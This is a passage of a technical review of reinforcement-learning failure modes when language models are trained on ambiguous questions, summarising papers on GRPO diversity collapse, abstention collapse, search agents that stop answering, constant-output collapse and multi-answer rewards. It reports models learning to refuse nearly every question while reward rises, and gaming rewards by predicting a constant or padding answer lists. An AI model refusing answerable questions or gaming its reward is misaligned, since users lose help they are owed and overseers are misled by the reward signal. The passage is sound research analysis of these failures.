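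Fan and colleagues propose two changes to training. The simpler one multiplies each positive advantage by the number of incorrect responses in the group, which gives hard questions more weight than easy ones. Tbilisi and Atlanta are multiplied by the same number, so this change cannot restore the balance between them. In the classifier, it only delayed the collapse. The other trains a second network to track which answers have come up often, and makes those answers less likely during sampling. Together, they kept both labels in use, but the second network made sampling about five times slower.

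On six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-14B solved an average of 76.4% of problems at least once in eight attempts with GRPO, and 78.8% with the simpler change. Fan and colleagues report each method's best checkpoint, which tends to inflate all the scores. The problems were not selected for ambiguity, and the scores do not measure whether the model kept several valid answers to the same question.

### Dividing the reward by the answer's probability

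Sinha and colleagues trace the drift to the factor $p_i$ in their equation, and propose cancelling it by dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it. They call this inverse probability scaling. With $r_i$ as the original reward, the ratio now changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = (r_i-r_j) - (p_i-p_j)\sum_k r_k$$

If the key accepts both cities, the rewards add up to 2 and the rate is 0 − (0.5 − 0.3) × 2 = −0.4. Atlanta now catches up with Tbilisi ten times as fast as it fell behind under the original equation. The process stops when each city has a probability of 0.5. In general, the policy settles on probabilities proportional to the rewards.

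The version for GRPO estimates each outcome's probability from its frequency in the group. If a group has five Tbilisi answers and three Atlanta answers, and the key includes both cities, plain GRPO would produce no update. This version divides the rewards by 5/8 and 3/8, which gives 1.6 for Tbilisi and 2.67 for Atlanta. The advantages become −0.77 and +1.29, the same as with the Tbilisi-only key but with the signs reversed.

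The correction depends on a sound answer key. If the key lists only Tbilisi, Atlanta still gets no reward and its probability goes to zero. If the key lists one city 60% of the time and the other 40%, their average rewards are 0.6 and 0.4, so the policy should settle on a 60/40 split, whereas ordinary training moves away from it.

However, small rewards for wrong answers become a problem. Suppose there are ten different well-formatted wrong answers and each earns 0.1. Together they earn 1 out of a total reward of 3, so a third of the policy's probability goes to wrong answers. The developer also needs a reliable way to recognise when two responses give the same answer. If "Tbilisi" and "the city of Tbilisi" count as separate outcomes, the correction will preserve different phrasings as well as different readings. Recognising equivalent answers is manageable for city names but much harder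 for long answers.

The main test on a language model used HypoSpace, a collection of puzzles, each with a known, finite set of valid answers. In one type, the model must propose a causal graph that fits a set of observations. Sinha and colleagues trained Gemma-3 4B, a small open model, on at most 50 puzzles in each of three domains and rewarded every valid answer equally. They then sampled the model repeatedly and measured what share of the valid answers it produced.

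| Puzzle type | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---:|---:|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

Both methods used a KL penalty, so the penalty alone was not enough to give GRPO broad coverage. The comparison does not include the untrained model, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from GRPO losing answers and how much from inverse scaling adding new ones.

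The gain also depends on the settings. On the causal puzzles, Sinha and colleagues tried 15 combinations of group size and lower limit on the estimated probability. The limit prevents very rare answers from getting huge rewards. The 43.9% in the table is the best of the 15 results. The worst was 17.6%, with groups of four, barely better than plain GRPO. Larger groups did not help consistently, and coverage with groups of 32 was between 25.6% and 35.3%, lower than the best results with groups of 8 or 16.

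HypoSpace puzzles closely resemble a question whose key lists every valid answer, but each puzzle has only one meaning, with several solutions. A policy that learns to vary its solutions might not learn to vary its interpretations, although the training signal would be the same. Inverse scaling also needs a count of how often each outcome occurs, so it does not transfer directly to methods such as PPO with a learned critic, which rely on a second network's estimates of future reward.

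### Winner-take-all in mathematics training

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the same rich-get-richer pattern in full training runs, using GRPO without a KL penalty to train three open models on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They found what they call a winner-take-all effect, in which training strengthened correct solutions that the original model was already likely to produce and weakened less likely correct ones.

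Nguyen and colleagues' explanation matches Sinha and colleagues' proof that the likelier of two correct responses gets the larger update. Nguyen and colleagues checked this with a softmax policy that had 50 possible actions, two of them correct, and uneven starting probabilities. REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, favoured the likelier correct action. Maximum likelihood, the objective used in supervised training, had made the two equally probable after ten updates.

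For the language models, the evidence comes from comparing success on one attempt with success over many. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, training raised the single-attempt accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 11.6% to 29.4%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 66.9% to 60.7%. The model became more reliable overall but no longer solved some problems that it could occasionally solve before training. On the 2024 problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, however, the same model's success over many attempts rose from 81.8% to 84.8%.

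These results are indirect evidence about ambiguous questions. A mathematics problem can have several valid solutions that reach the same answer, so success over many attempts falls only when the model loses all or nearly all of its workable solutions. A policy could stop answering Atlanta without affecting this measure, because Tbilisi would still count as correct.

A closer parallel is how Qwen2.5-Math models choose between writing code and reasoning in words. During training, the share of Minerva solutions that used code fell steadily, even though code had the higher initial accuracy on Minerva. The models shifted to reasoning in words, which had the higher initial accuracy on the training problems. Similarly, a policy that learns to read "Georgia" as the country could wrongly apply that reading when users mean the US state.

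Nguyen and colleagues' remedy, SELF, trains only on problems where the model's most likely response is wrong, and adds a supervised term to preserve earlier behaviour. It raised the share of Minerva problems that the 7-billion-parameter model solved within 256 attempts to 71.7%, higher than before training.

The policy's most likely answer to the Georgia question is Tbilisi, so the filter would drop the question from training under either the Tbilisi-only key or the two-city key. The policy would then keep giving both answers, unless training on other questions changed this. If the key listed only Atlanta, the question would stay in training until Atlanta became the most likely answer. The filter can therefore limit the damage from an incomplete key, but only when the key includes the policy's most likely answer.

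### When the correct answer is a set

Questions with several correct answers do not always cause problems. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware Reshaping of Reinforcement Signals for Multi-Answer Reasoning*, trained models on MC-TACO, a dataset of questions about time and everyday events. For instance, after a boy leaves a pond, he might dry off, go home or have a bath. Each question had four options, at least one of them correct, and the policy had to list all the correct ones in one response. A complete and correct list earned 1, an incomplete list with no errors earned −0.5, and anything else earned −1. Formatting was scored separately.

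The EARS paper compared its method with supervised training and plain GRPO. It also used MMLU-Multi, a harder set of knowledge questions whose answers came from GPT-4o-mini. The figures are the percentage of test questions on which the model chose exactly the right set of options.

| Method | MC-TACO, Qwen2.5-7B | MC-TACO, Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU-Multi, Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU-Multi, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
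| Before training | 18.7 | 18.9 | 48.2 | 40.4 |
| Supervised training | 71.4 | 61.3 | 58.4 | 47.8 |
| GRPO | 82.2 | 64.0 | 59.2 | 49.2 |
| EARS | 89.2 | 79.6 | 62.9 | 54.5 |

Plain GRPO beat supervised training in all four comparisons, so having several valid answers does not by itself make a GRPO run fail. The clearest gain was 10.8 points on MC-TACO with Qwen2.5-7B, or about 49 of the 455 test questions. The gains on MMLU-Multi were about one point, which could easily be chance.

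These runs had two advantages over the Georgia example: only the complete set of correct options earned full reward, so leaving one out always lowered the policy's reward, and a KL penalty was in place. But the questions had several correct options under one reading, so applying the result to ambiguous questions is an inference.

Li and colleagues argue that GRPO still converges too early on a few responses, because it scores each one only against the others in its group. Suppose that early in training, three of eight responses give an incomplete list and five contain an error. The incomplete lists get an advantage of +1.29 despite their negative reward, because the rest of the group did worse. GRPO then reinforces leaving options out. If one of the five responses with errors had been complete and correct, it would have received +2.46 and the incomplete lists only +0.10.

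EARS changes how GRPO calculates the mean and standard deviation of the rewards by giving more weight to responses in which the model was less certain of its words, as measured by entropy. This extra weight fades to zero by halfway through training. EARS also adds a reward for good reasoning, which applies only when the final answer is correct. Most of the gain came from the weighting, which on its own raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MC-TACO from 82.2% to 87.5%. The reasoning reward alone raised it to 82.9%.

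It is less clear why the weighting works. Li and colleagues say it gives uncertain responses more influence on training, but their formula can do the opposite. In a group of eight responses where the one correct response gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, plain GRPO gives the correct response an advantage of +2.6. With the weighting at its initial strength, the published formula gives it +1.2 if it is the most uncertain response and +9.0 if it is the most confident. An uncertain response contributes more to the average, so it stands out less from it. The accuracy gains are large enough to take seriously, but they do not confirm the proposed explanation.

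Li and colleagues also tracked how many different sets of options received positive reinforcement. The number fell during training under both methods, but stayed higher under EARS for the first 1,500 steps. The chance that at least one of eight samples was correct rose quickly under both methods and ended at a similar level, so the methods differed mainly early in training.

Adding a bonus for high entropy was less effective. The bonus kept raising entropy, which spiked sharply near the end of training, but accuracy did not rise with it. After about 1,400 steps, EARS without its reasoning reward was more accurate, even though its entropy stayed low.

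## How narrowing on some questions becomes failure on all of them

A language model uses the same parameters for every question, so an update computed on one question also changes its responses to others. If training makes the policy less likely to answer "What is the capital of Georgia?", it will probably become a little less likely to answer "What is the capital of France?" too. The effect is strongest between questions that the network processes in similar ways. Without this effect, training could not improve responses to new questions, but it also means that behavior rewarded on ambiguous questions can spread to questions where it brings no reward.

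A policy with separate parameters for each question would not fail in this way. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves this for policies that can decline to answer. With one free parameter per question, the policy learns to answer where answering yields more reward than abstaining, and to abstain elsewhere, except in a narrow band of borderline cases. When the questions share parameters, the same reward can drive the policy to abstain on all of them.

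### Declining to answer

Some developers discourage made-up answers with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If an answer has probability $q$ of matching the answer key, its average reward is $q - λ(1-q)$, so answering is better than abstaining only when $q$ is above $λ/(1+λ)$. With the penalty of 4.5 that Che and colleagues use in their simulations, the threshold is 0.82.

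An ambiguous question can put this threshold out of reach. Suppose the key for the Georgia question lists Tbilisi 60% of the time and Atlanta 40%. The better answer, Tbilisi, then earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 4.5 = −1.2 on average, so abstaining earns more even if the policy knows both capitals. If the key always listed Tbilisi, this problem would disappear once the policy learned to give that answer. It would remain on questions where the policy cannot predict which reading the key follows.

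Suppose the training set also contains clear questions that the policy answers correctly 95% of the time. Each earns 0.725 on average. If half the questions are clear and half are like the Georgia question, a policy that answers everything loses an average of 0.24 per question. Che and colleagues show that collapse requires a loss of this kind. In this example, ambiguous questions must make up more than 38% of the training set to cause such a loss, or more than 14% if the penalty is 9. Hard questions that the policy gets wrong add to the loss, so in practice a smaller share of ambiguous questions could be enough.

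Abstaining spreads from question to question through whatever they have in common, such as a general bias towards the token that begins a refusal. Ambiguous questions increase this bias more than clear questions reduce it. As the bias grows, the policy answers fewer questions of either kind, so it has fewer chances to earn reward on the clear ones. A KL penalty does not prevent this, because its pull fades along with the reward signal. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, so the collapse looks like steady improvement on a chart of the reward. The reward's distance from zero shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time.

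Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, using a mix of factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA that the model usually got right and ones it usually got wrong. The first token of each response had to be either an answer marker or a refusal marker, so the researchers could directly read the probability that the model would answer. They trained the model with RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group but does not divide by the standard deviation.

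In all three runs, the median probability of answering 500 held-out questions that the model could answer fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. When the researchers forced the model to respond, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the ability to answer. In a paired control, they removed the reward signal from the difficult questions, which the model could not answer, and changed nothing else. The median stayed at 1.000, so the reward on the difficult questions caused the collapse.

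A larger model, with seven billion parameters, also collapsed by step 10. It stayed near a probability of 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, then partly recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900, with a median of 1.0 but a mean of 0.65. Because the recovery was partial and comes from a single run, a developer could not count on further training to reverse a collapse.

GRPO can also cancel the effect of the penalty's size. When the policy rarely answers, a group usually contains at most one answer. In a group with one answer and seven abstentions, the answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if it matches the key and −2.65 if it does not, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The policy then learns as though the penalty were 1, which lowers the threshold from 0.82 to 0.5. On the Georgia question, where the best chance is 0.6, GRPO would push the policy towards abstaining while answers were common and back towards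 answering once they were rare. The answer rate would settle at a level that depends on the group size instead of the penalty. Some versions of GRPO discard groups with identical rewards and sample again, but Che and colleagues prove that this leaves the expected drift per sampled response unchanged.

Their remedy is to make the policy answer every question during training and state its confidence. The reward combines a score for correctness with the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. The developer withholds answers whose confidence falls below a threshold, but only after training. On the Georgia question, a well-calibrated policy would report a confidence of 0.6, and a threshold of 0.82 would withhold the answer without affecting the question about France. The correctness score needs a weight above 1 because, with the Brier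 score alone, the policy can gain reward on hard questions by becoming less accurate and reporting a correspondingly low confidence.

With this reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered between 78% and 81% of questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A small classifier read the model's confidence from its internal state, so the results do not show that the model could learn to state its confidence in words.

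Che and colleagues did not select questions for ambiguity, and they built the training mixture so that answering every question would lose reward. Applying their result to ambiguous questions is therefore an inference, though a fairly small one, because the only property of a question used in the theory is the chance that an answer to it matches the key. Penalties do not always cause collapse. Che and colleagues cite two earlier methods, TruthRL and TIAR, that used a penalty of 1 and reduced false answers without runaway refusal.

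### Missing answers in search agents

Policies can also stop answering when wrong answers carry no penalty. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied Search-R1, a method for training models that search Wikipedia before answering. The researchers used PPO to train Qwen2.5 models on NQ and on HotpotQA, which consists of multi-step questions. One reward was F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the listed answer, and another was exact match, which gives credit only for the whole answer.

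Training with F1 was less stable. When the overall score dropped sharply, so did the share of responses that contained an answer, while the accuracy of the remaining answers held fairly steady. The score fell because the policy had stopped giving answers, not because it had become worse at answering.

Xu and colleagues attribute this to the reward giving zero to both wrong and missing answers, but that cannot be the whole explanation. An answer with any chance of being right earns more on average than no answer, and training with exact match, which also gives zero in both cases, was more stable. Equal scores do explain why the reward doesn't correct the policy on a question where all its answers earn zero. If the key lists only Tbilisi and the policy has come to read Georgia as the US state, answering Atlanta earns no more than leaving the answer blank.

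A reward penalty of 0.1 for not searching and another 0.1 for not answering stopped the policy from avoiding answers. The table shows the average share of exact matches across seven benchmarks.

| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---:|---:|
| F1 | 39.1% | 28.8% |
| Exact match | 42.2% | 29.7% |
| F1 with penalties for missing actions | 42.9% | 32.1% |

A developer who wants the policy to ask clarifying questions would have to exempt them from the penalty. Otherwise, the policy would receive the same penalty for asking which Georgia the user means as for saying nothing.

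### Settling on a safe constant

A policy can also give every question the same moderately rewarded response. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* trained Qwen2.5-7B to predict what percentage of people would choose each of two options, such as $27 for certain or a gamble that pays $25 with 90% probability and $92 with 10%. The policy wrote out its reasoning before giving the percentages. Its main reward was 1 minus the gap between its prediction and the real share.

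Under standard GRPO, the policy ended up doing the same short expected-value calculation on every problem and then predicting 50% for each option. An even split was also the most common result in the human data. Rewards based on squared error or cross-entropy did not help, and neither did a bonus for varied predictions.

Training worked once the researchers stopped dividing advantages by the standard deviation. Suppose half the predictions in one group earn 0.90 and half earn 0.91, while in another group half earn 0.50 and half earn 0.90. After the division, both groups have advantages of +1 and −1, so a trivial improvement counts as much as a large one. Without it, the advantages are ±0.005 in the first group and ±0.2 in the second, so the large difference has 40 times the effect. The researchers attribute the failure to the extra weight the division gives problems with little variation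 in reward. The repaired policy predicted human choices about as well as a model trained with supervised learning, so the constant policy was not the best available.

A control experiment in the same paper more closely resembles an ambiguous question with an unpredictable answer key. The researchers replaced the human choice rates with random numbers between 0% and 100%. The policy again predicted 50% for everything, and its reasoning often turned into gibberish in several languages. This happened even without the division by the standard deviation. With random targets, always predicting 50% gets an average reward of 0.75, and no other strategy does better. Because the reasoning no longer affected the reward, the reward did nothing to keep it coherent.

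The policy failed because the targets were unpredictable, not just because they were artificial. When the researchers generated targets from a rule that favoured the option with fewer possible outcomes, the policy learned the rule and its reward climbed towards 0.97. An answer key that switches randomly between Tbilisi and Atlanta is only partly unpredictable, because Savannah would still always be wrong. A text answer also has no obvious equivalent of 50% unless the reward gives partial credit for one. If "It depends on what you mean" earned some reward on every question, the policy could learn to give that safe answer every time.

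The repeated response can also be a question. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B to find out how people like things explained. The policy could ask a simulated user about five preferences, such as humour or formal definitions, before another model wrote a response. The only reward, given at the end, measured how well that response suited the user.

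In one medical example, the policy asked eight users with entirely different preferences the same first three questions, about hands-on verification, storytelling and error prevention. None of the three matched anything the users cared about. Bose and colleagues also measured how often two users who gave different answers to a question received different follow-up questions. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the rate was 0%.

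The AIME result is the clearest sign of collapse, because the same model without training adapted its follow-up questions 29.1% of the time. On the other three sets of tasks, the trained policy adapted its questions 21% to 28% of the time, about as often as the untrained model. The fixed questions still had some value on AIME, where the policy scored 76.2% of the way from a generic response to one written with full knowledge of the user, compared with 74.3% for assuming average preferences. On the other three sets, the policy scored lower than that assumption, which requires no questions.

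Bose and colleagues explain that a single reward at the end does not show which of the five questions was useful, so training favours a sequence that does reasonably well on average. They describe the tasks as unambiguous, but the user's hidden preference varied, which is similar to a hidden intention to ask about Georgia the country or Georgia the state. If a model trained with GRPO learned to ask "Which Georgia do you mean?" in the same way, it might ask for clarification whatever the user said, but the experiment did not test this.

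### Majority votes across many questions

A majority-vote reward favours whichever answer is already most common, so training on the Georgia question alone would narrow the policy towards that answer. Ding explains how training on many such questions can instead make the policy give the same answer to all of them.

The starting point was a finding by He and colleagues, which Ding reports, that training of this kind was stable with 128 problems or fewer but consistently failed with 512 or more. Ding's model gives each problem two possible answers, + and −, and a logit $z_i$ that measures how strongly the policy favours +. Part of this logit is specific to the problem and part comes from a parameter that all the problems share. On average, the logits change as follows:

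$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $N$ is the number of problems, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly the shared parameter affects each problem. The term $F(z_i)$ is the average push on problem $i$ towards its current majority answer, and $\langle F\rangle$ is the average push over all the problems. Each problem's own part moves more slowly as $N$ grows, because that problem comes up less often in training. The shared part moves at a rate that does not depend on $N$, because every problem contributes to it.

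If half the problems lean towards + and half towards −, the shared pushes cancel. A chance imbalance in sampling can then tip all the problems slightly towards +. Problems that already lean towards + get a stronger push, the others get a weaker one, and the imbalance grows. With three samples per problem, it keeps growing while the policy's probability of its preferred answer is below about 0.79. Above that, further confidence weakens the push and the imbalance shrinks. A larger training set keeps the problems undecided for longer, which gives the imbalance more time to flip the problems that lean towards −.

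In simulations with λ set to 0.1 and problems starting at a probability of about 0.62, the critical number of problems was around 536. Each problem kept its own answer below that number, but above it all the problems ended on the same answer and accuracy fell to chance. Halving λ increased the critical number by a factor of four to five. If wrong answers are ignored, the illustrative Georgia policy answers Tbilisi rather than Atlanta with probability 0.625, so it starts well inside the unstable range.

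Ding then tested the role of shared parameters in a small Transformer, the type of network that language models use. The network received six digits and had to decide whether the first three had a larger sum than the last three. One version ran on each input twice, the second time with the two halves swapped, and subtracted one output from the other, so any change that pushed all inputs towards the same answer cancelled out. This version never collapsed. When Ding added a shared bias back in, the collapses returned, and a strong enough bias made nearly every run fail. This is direct experimental evidence that the failure spreads through a shared component, although the network was far simpler than a language model.

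The theory was less successful at predicting individual outcomes. Predictions based on the network before training were correct in 71% of cases, and most of the errors underestimated the risk. In one network, 17 of 42 runs collapsed even though almost none of its problems started in the unstable range. Rewarding the network for using + and − equally often overall stopped it from giving one answer to everything, but its answers then followed another shared pattern unrelated to the task, and its accuracy still fell to chance.

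Ding did not study ambiguous questions, but they might increase the risk, because a policy that splits its answers between two valid readings is undecided in exactly the sense the model requires. The shared pattern could be a preference for countries over states whenever a place name has both meanings, rather than just a particular answer such as Tbilisi.

Developers can counter narrowing with exploration, meaning any term in training that keeps the policy spread over several answers. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) calculate how strong exploration has to be for a single question. The policy always settles on one leading answer if exploration is below a lower boundary, and always stays spread out if it is above an upper one. Between the two boundaries, the result depends on the starting probabilities.

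When the reward is the probability that another response agrees and exploration pulls the policy towards equal probabilities, the lower boundary is $1/n$ and the upper one is $n/(4(n-1))$, where $n$ is the number of possible answers. For the Georgia question, with the wrong answers treated as one outcome, these are 0.333 and 0.375. If exploration has a weight of 0.1, the probability of Tbilisi ends at about 93%. At weights above 0.375, the policy gives one third to each outcome. This keeps Atlanta but also raises the probability of a wrong answer from 0.2 to 0.33, because this kind of exploration treats every answer alike, whether it is a valid minority reading or a mistake.

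The required weight depends on the reward and on the order of the calculations. With ten answers and groups of 16, the boundaries are 0.363 and 0.766 under a majority-vote reward, compared with 0.0875 and 0.243 when each response's reward is the share of other responses that agree with it. A bonus for rare answers has to be two to three times as large if the developer adds it after GRPO divides by the standard deviation instead of before. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes responses more varied, slows the collapse but does not prevent it.

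Hwang and Hwang also tried the bonus on MATH-500, a set of math problems. Adding it before the division prevented collapse and raised the share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts, but it lowered accuracy on a single attempt. Their theory covers one question at a time, so it does not show that the same weight would stop a shared pattern from spreading.

Wrong majority answers are another part of the problem. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that three Qwen3 models trained on mathematics problems with majority votes improved at first and then deteriorated rapidly. The majority answers were already becoming less accurate before the sharp decline. Using the true answers to exclude problems with a wrong majority stabilised performance. This fits Ding's account, because a shared answer can then earn reward only on problems where it is correct.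 The same filter would be harmful on an ambiguous question if the answer key omitted a valid answer such as Atlanta, because it would treat a majority for Atlanta as an error.

### Correct and incorrect responses that share text

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, including tokens from useful steps. Suppose a policy searches for "capital of Georgia", reads about both the country and the US state, and answers Atlanta. If the answer key lists only Tbilisi, GRPO lowers the probability of the search as well as the answer.

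When all eight responses in a group use the same search, their advantages add up to zero, so the pushes on the shared text cancel out and do no direct harm. They no longer cancel when the correct responses use different searches. Suppose a group has five Tbilisi responses at +0.77 each and three Atlanta responses at −1.29 each. If all three Atlanta responses but only two of the Tbilisi ones use the same query, the advantages attached to it add up to −2.32, and training makes that query less likely even though it led to correct answers.

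*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) identifies this kind of interference as the main cause of collapse in search agents. The paper calls it lazy likelihood displacement: the probability of correct responses stagnates or falls even though the reward should raise it. According to the paper's theory, the problem is worse when incorrect responses have internal representations similar to those of correct ones, and when the policy gives incorrect responses a low probability, which enlarges their effect on the update.

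When Qwen2.5-3B was trained on NQ questions, the probability of correct responses barely changed at first while the reward rose. Between about steps 60 and 120, the probability fell slowly while the reward kept rising. After that, it dropped sharply and the size of the updates surged. By step 140, about 60% of incorrect responses began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct response. Training was therefore penalising more good searches as the model made them more often.

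To measure the effect on individual questions, the researchers took the model at several points in training, applied a single GRPO update for one question, and then reset it. Between steps 120 and 140, correct responses became less probable for more than half of the questions. As the responses became less probable, each update did more damage. The model eventually produced random tokens even in its opening search, which made its responses unusable on any question.

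Deng and colleagues trained four models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, on NQ and HotpotQA. With plain GRPO, all four collapsed within 300 steps. The proposed remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty when an update lowers the probability of a search or an answer in a response with a non-negative advantage. The penalty applies only to the tokens whose probability fell.

The penalty's effect depends on its weight. On the instruction-tuned 3B model, training collapsed around step 200 without the penalty and around step 220 with a weight of 0.01. With a weight of 0.2, training continued past step 500 without collapsing, and the same weight stabilised all four models. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 35.0% with plain GRPO to 48.0% with the penalty for the 7B base model, and from 39.6% to 48.3% for the instruction-tuned one. The plain GRPO figures come from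 the original Search-R1 work and use the best checkpoint before collapse, so they do not include the damage from collapse.

An incomplete answer key could make this interference worse. An Atlanta response can contain a sensible search and sound reasoning, so it can resemble a Tbilisi response much more closely than a careless error would. LLDS would protect the Tbilisi responses and any search text they share with the Atlanta response, but not the Atlanta answer itself, which still has a negative advantage. This is an inference from the mechanism, because Deng and colleagues did not compare ambiguous questions with clear ones.

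### How well training tolerates ambiguous questions

None of these papers attributes a collapse to ambiguous questions, and the search-agent experiments suggest that a training run can include many such questions without failing altogether. Xu and colleagues and Deng and colleagues both trained on NQ and HotpotQA. Roughly a fifth to a half of NQ questions have several answers, according to the counts in AmbigQA and A²Search. The share across the two datasets combined is unknown but was probably substantial.

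Ambiguous questions alone were not enough to cause constant responses or broken output, since some runs on this data collapsed and others finished with good accuracy. Xu and colleagues prevented answer avoidance with two small penalties, and Deng and colleagues prevented broken output with LLDS, both without removing any ambiguous questions. Results also depended on the training algorithm. Xu and colleagues compared three algorithms and found that GRPO was the least stable, while REINFORCE, the simplest, had the highest average accuracy at 43.7%.

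These successful runs could still have narrowed without anyone noticing, because the benchmarks count only matches with listed answers. They used the same questions as the runs that collapsed, so they don't show that ambiguity was harmless in those runs. Isolating the effect of ambiguity would take two runs with the same settings and equally difficult questions, with ambiguous questions in only one of them.

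## Rewarding several answers or a clarifying question

When each response contains one answer, a policy that always answers Tbilisi gets full reward even if the answer key also accepts Atlanta. Inverse probability scaling avoids this by counting answers across a group of responses. Alternatively, a single response can be allowed to cover both readings, and the reward can depend on whether it does.

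A policy can respond to "What is the capital of Georgia?" by picking one reading and answering "Tbilisi", by answering for several readings ("Tbilisi for the country, Atlanta for the US state"), or by asking which Georgia the user means. Listing answers works well when they are few and short, but is awkward on a small screen or in speech. A clarifying question keeps the final answer short but makes the user reply first. A single answer is best when one reading is much more likely than the others.

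If the policy gives the same two-city list every time, its entropy is low, but the user still gets an answer for each reading. However, rewarding lists and clarifying questions may lead the policy to list answers that fit no reading, or to ask for clarification when the question is already clear.

### The A²Search reward

A²Search lets the policy give any number of answers and scores the whole set with AnsF1. Precision is the share of the given answers that are in the key, recall is the share of the key's answers that the policy gave, and AnsF1 combines the two:

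$$\text{AnsF1} = \frac{2 \times \text{correct answers given}}{\text{answers given} + \text{answers in the key}}$$

Zhang and colleagues convert this score into a reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0.1 & \text{if the format is valid but no answer is correct} \\ 1 - \alpha(1 - \text{AnsF1}) & \text{if at least one answer is correct} \end{cases}$$

A valid response includes some reasoning, at least one successful search and exactly one answer block, which can hold several answers. The parameter α sets how much the reward drops when the list of answers is incomplete or padded. With α = 0.4, the value used in training, any response with a correct answer earns a reward above 0.6.

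The table applies the formulas to the Georgia question, as an illustration.

| Answers given | AnsF1, both cities in key | Reward | AnsF1, only Tbilisi in key | Reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tbilisi | 0.67 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tbilisi, Atlanta | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Tbilisi, Atlanta, Savannah | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Savannah | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

Suppose the policy assigns probability 1 to Tbilisi being in the key and probability $p$ to Atlanta being there too. Answering only Tbilisi gives an average AnsF1 of $\frac{2}{3}p + (1-p) = 1 - \frac{p}{3}$. Answering with both cities gives $p + \frac{2}{3}(1-p) = \frac{2}{3} + \frac{p}{3}$, which is higher when $p$ is above one half, so the policy should add Atlanta only then. Changing α does not move this threshold, because the reward increases linearly with AnsF1 once one answer is correct.

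The threshold changes if the first answer might be wrong. Suppose the key lists Tbilisi 60% of the time and Atlanta 40% of the time, but never both. The best policy under the simple reward was to always answer Tbilisi. Under the A²Search reward, Tbilisi alone earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64 on average, while listing both earns 0.87 every time. Listing both is better unless one city has more than an 85% chance of being in the key.

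Rewarding responses that list several answers protects Atlanta, but it also encourages guessing on hard questions. When a question has only one reading and the policy is unsure which of two answers is right, listing both also raises its expected reward, because the reward does not distinguish uncertainty about what the user means from uncertainty about the facts.

GRPO also can't reinforce responses that list both cities unless the model already produces some. If the key includes both cities and a group has five answers of Tbilisi, two of Atlanta and one that lists both, the complete response gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. If none of the eight lists both, they all earn 0.87, so the group produces no update. The training prompt therefore has to elicit some lists from the start.

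Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with this reward and the extended answer keys from their audit, without a KL penalty. The resulting A²Search-7B averaged an AnsF1@1 of 48.4 on four multi-step benchmarks. AnsF1@1 is the AnsF1 of one response, on a scale of 0 to 100. ReSearch-32B, which is more than four times as large, scored 46.2. SinSearch-7B is a better comparison because it trained on the same questions with the original single-answer keys, and it scored 44.4.

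Some of this gain comes from having more guesses. Each question in these benchmarks has one listed answer. An extra answer gives the model another chance to match it, but lowers AnsF1 if it doesn't match, even when it is valid. Pooling three responses from SinSearch-7B found the listed answer 49.8% of the time, close to A²Search-7B's 51.2% from one response. But the pooled answers had a lower AnsF1 (46.0) than A²Search-7B's, so A²Search's extra answers were better than those from repeated sampling.

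AmbigQA is a more direct test because its questions can have several listed answers. A²Search-7B scored 48.1 on it, compared with 44.6 for SinSearch-7B, and had a recall of 43.2% rather than 38.4%. The improvement is modest, and A²Search-7B still missed more than half of the listed answers. A third model, trained directly on AmbigQA, scored 47.5 on it but only 31.1 on the multi-step benchmarks.

The number of answers per question suggests that A²Search also hedged when it was unsure of the facts. The 7B model gave one answer to about three quarters of all questions, but it gave several to 47% of MuSiQue questions. The automated check had found alternative answers for only 19.7% of MuSiQue questions, though it probably missed some. The model also scored lowest on MuSiQue, so it was probably unsure more often there. It gave more than three answers to 6.9% of the benchmark's questions, and the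 reported averages imply that these lists averaged about 11 answers. The 3B model never gave more than three answers on MuSiQue.

A larger α would discourage long lists. When the key has one answer, a list of 11 answers that includes it earns 0.67 at α = 0.4 but would earn 0.33 at α = 0.8. But a larger α would also weaken the incentive to mention a second reading when the policy is uncertain which one is meant.

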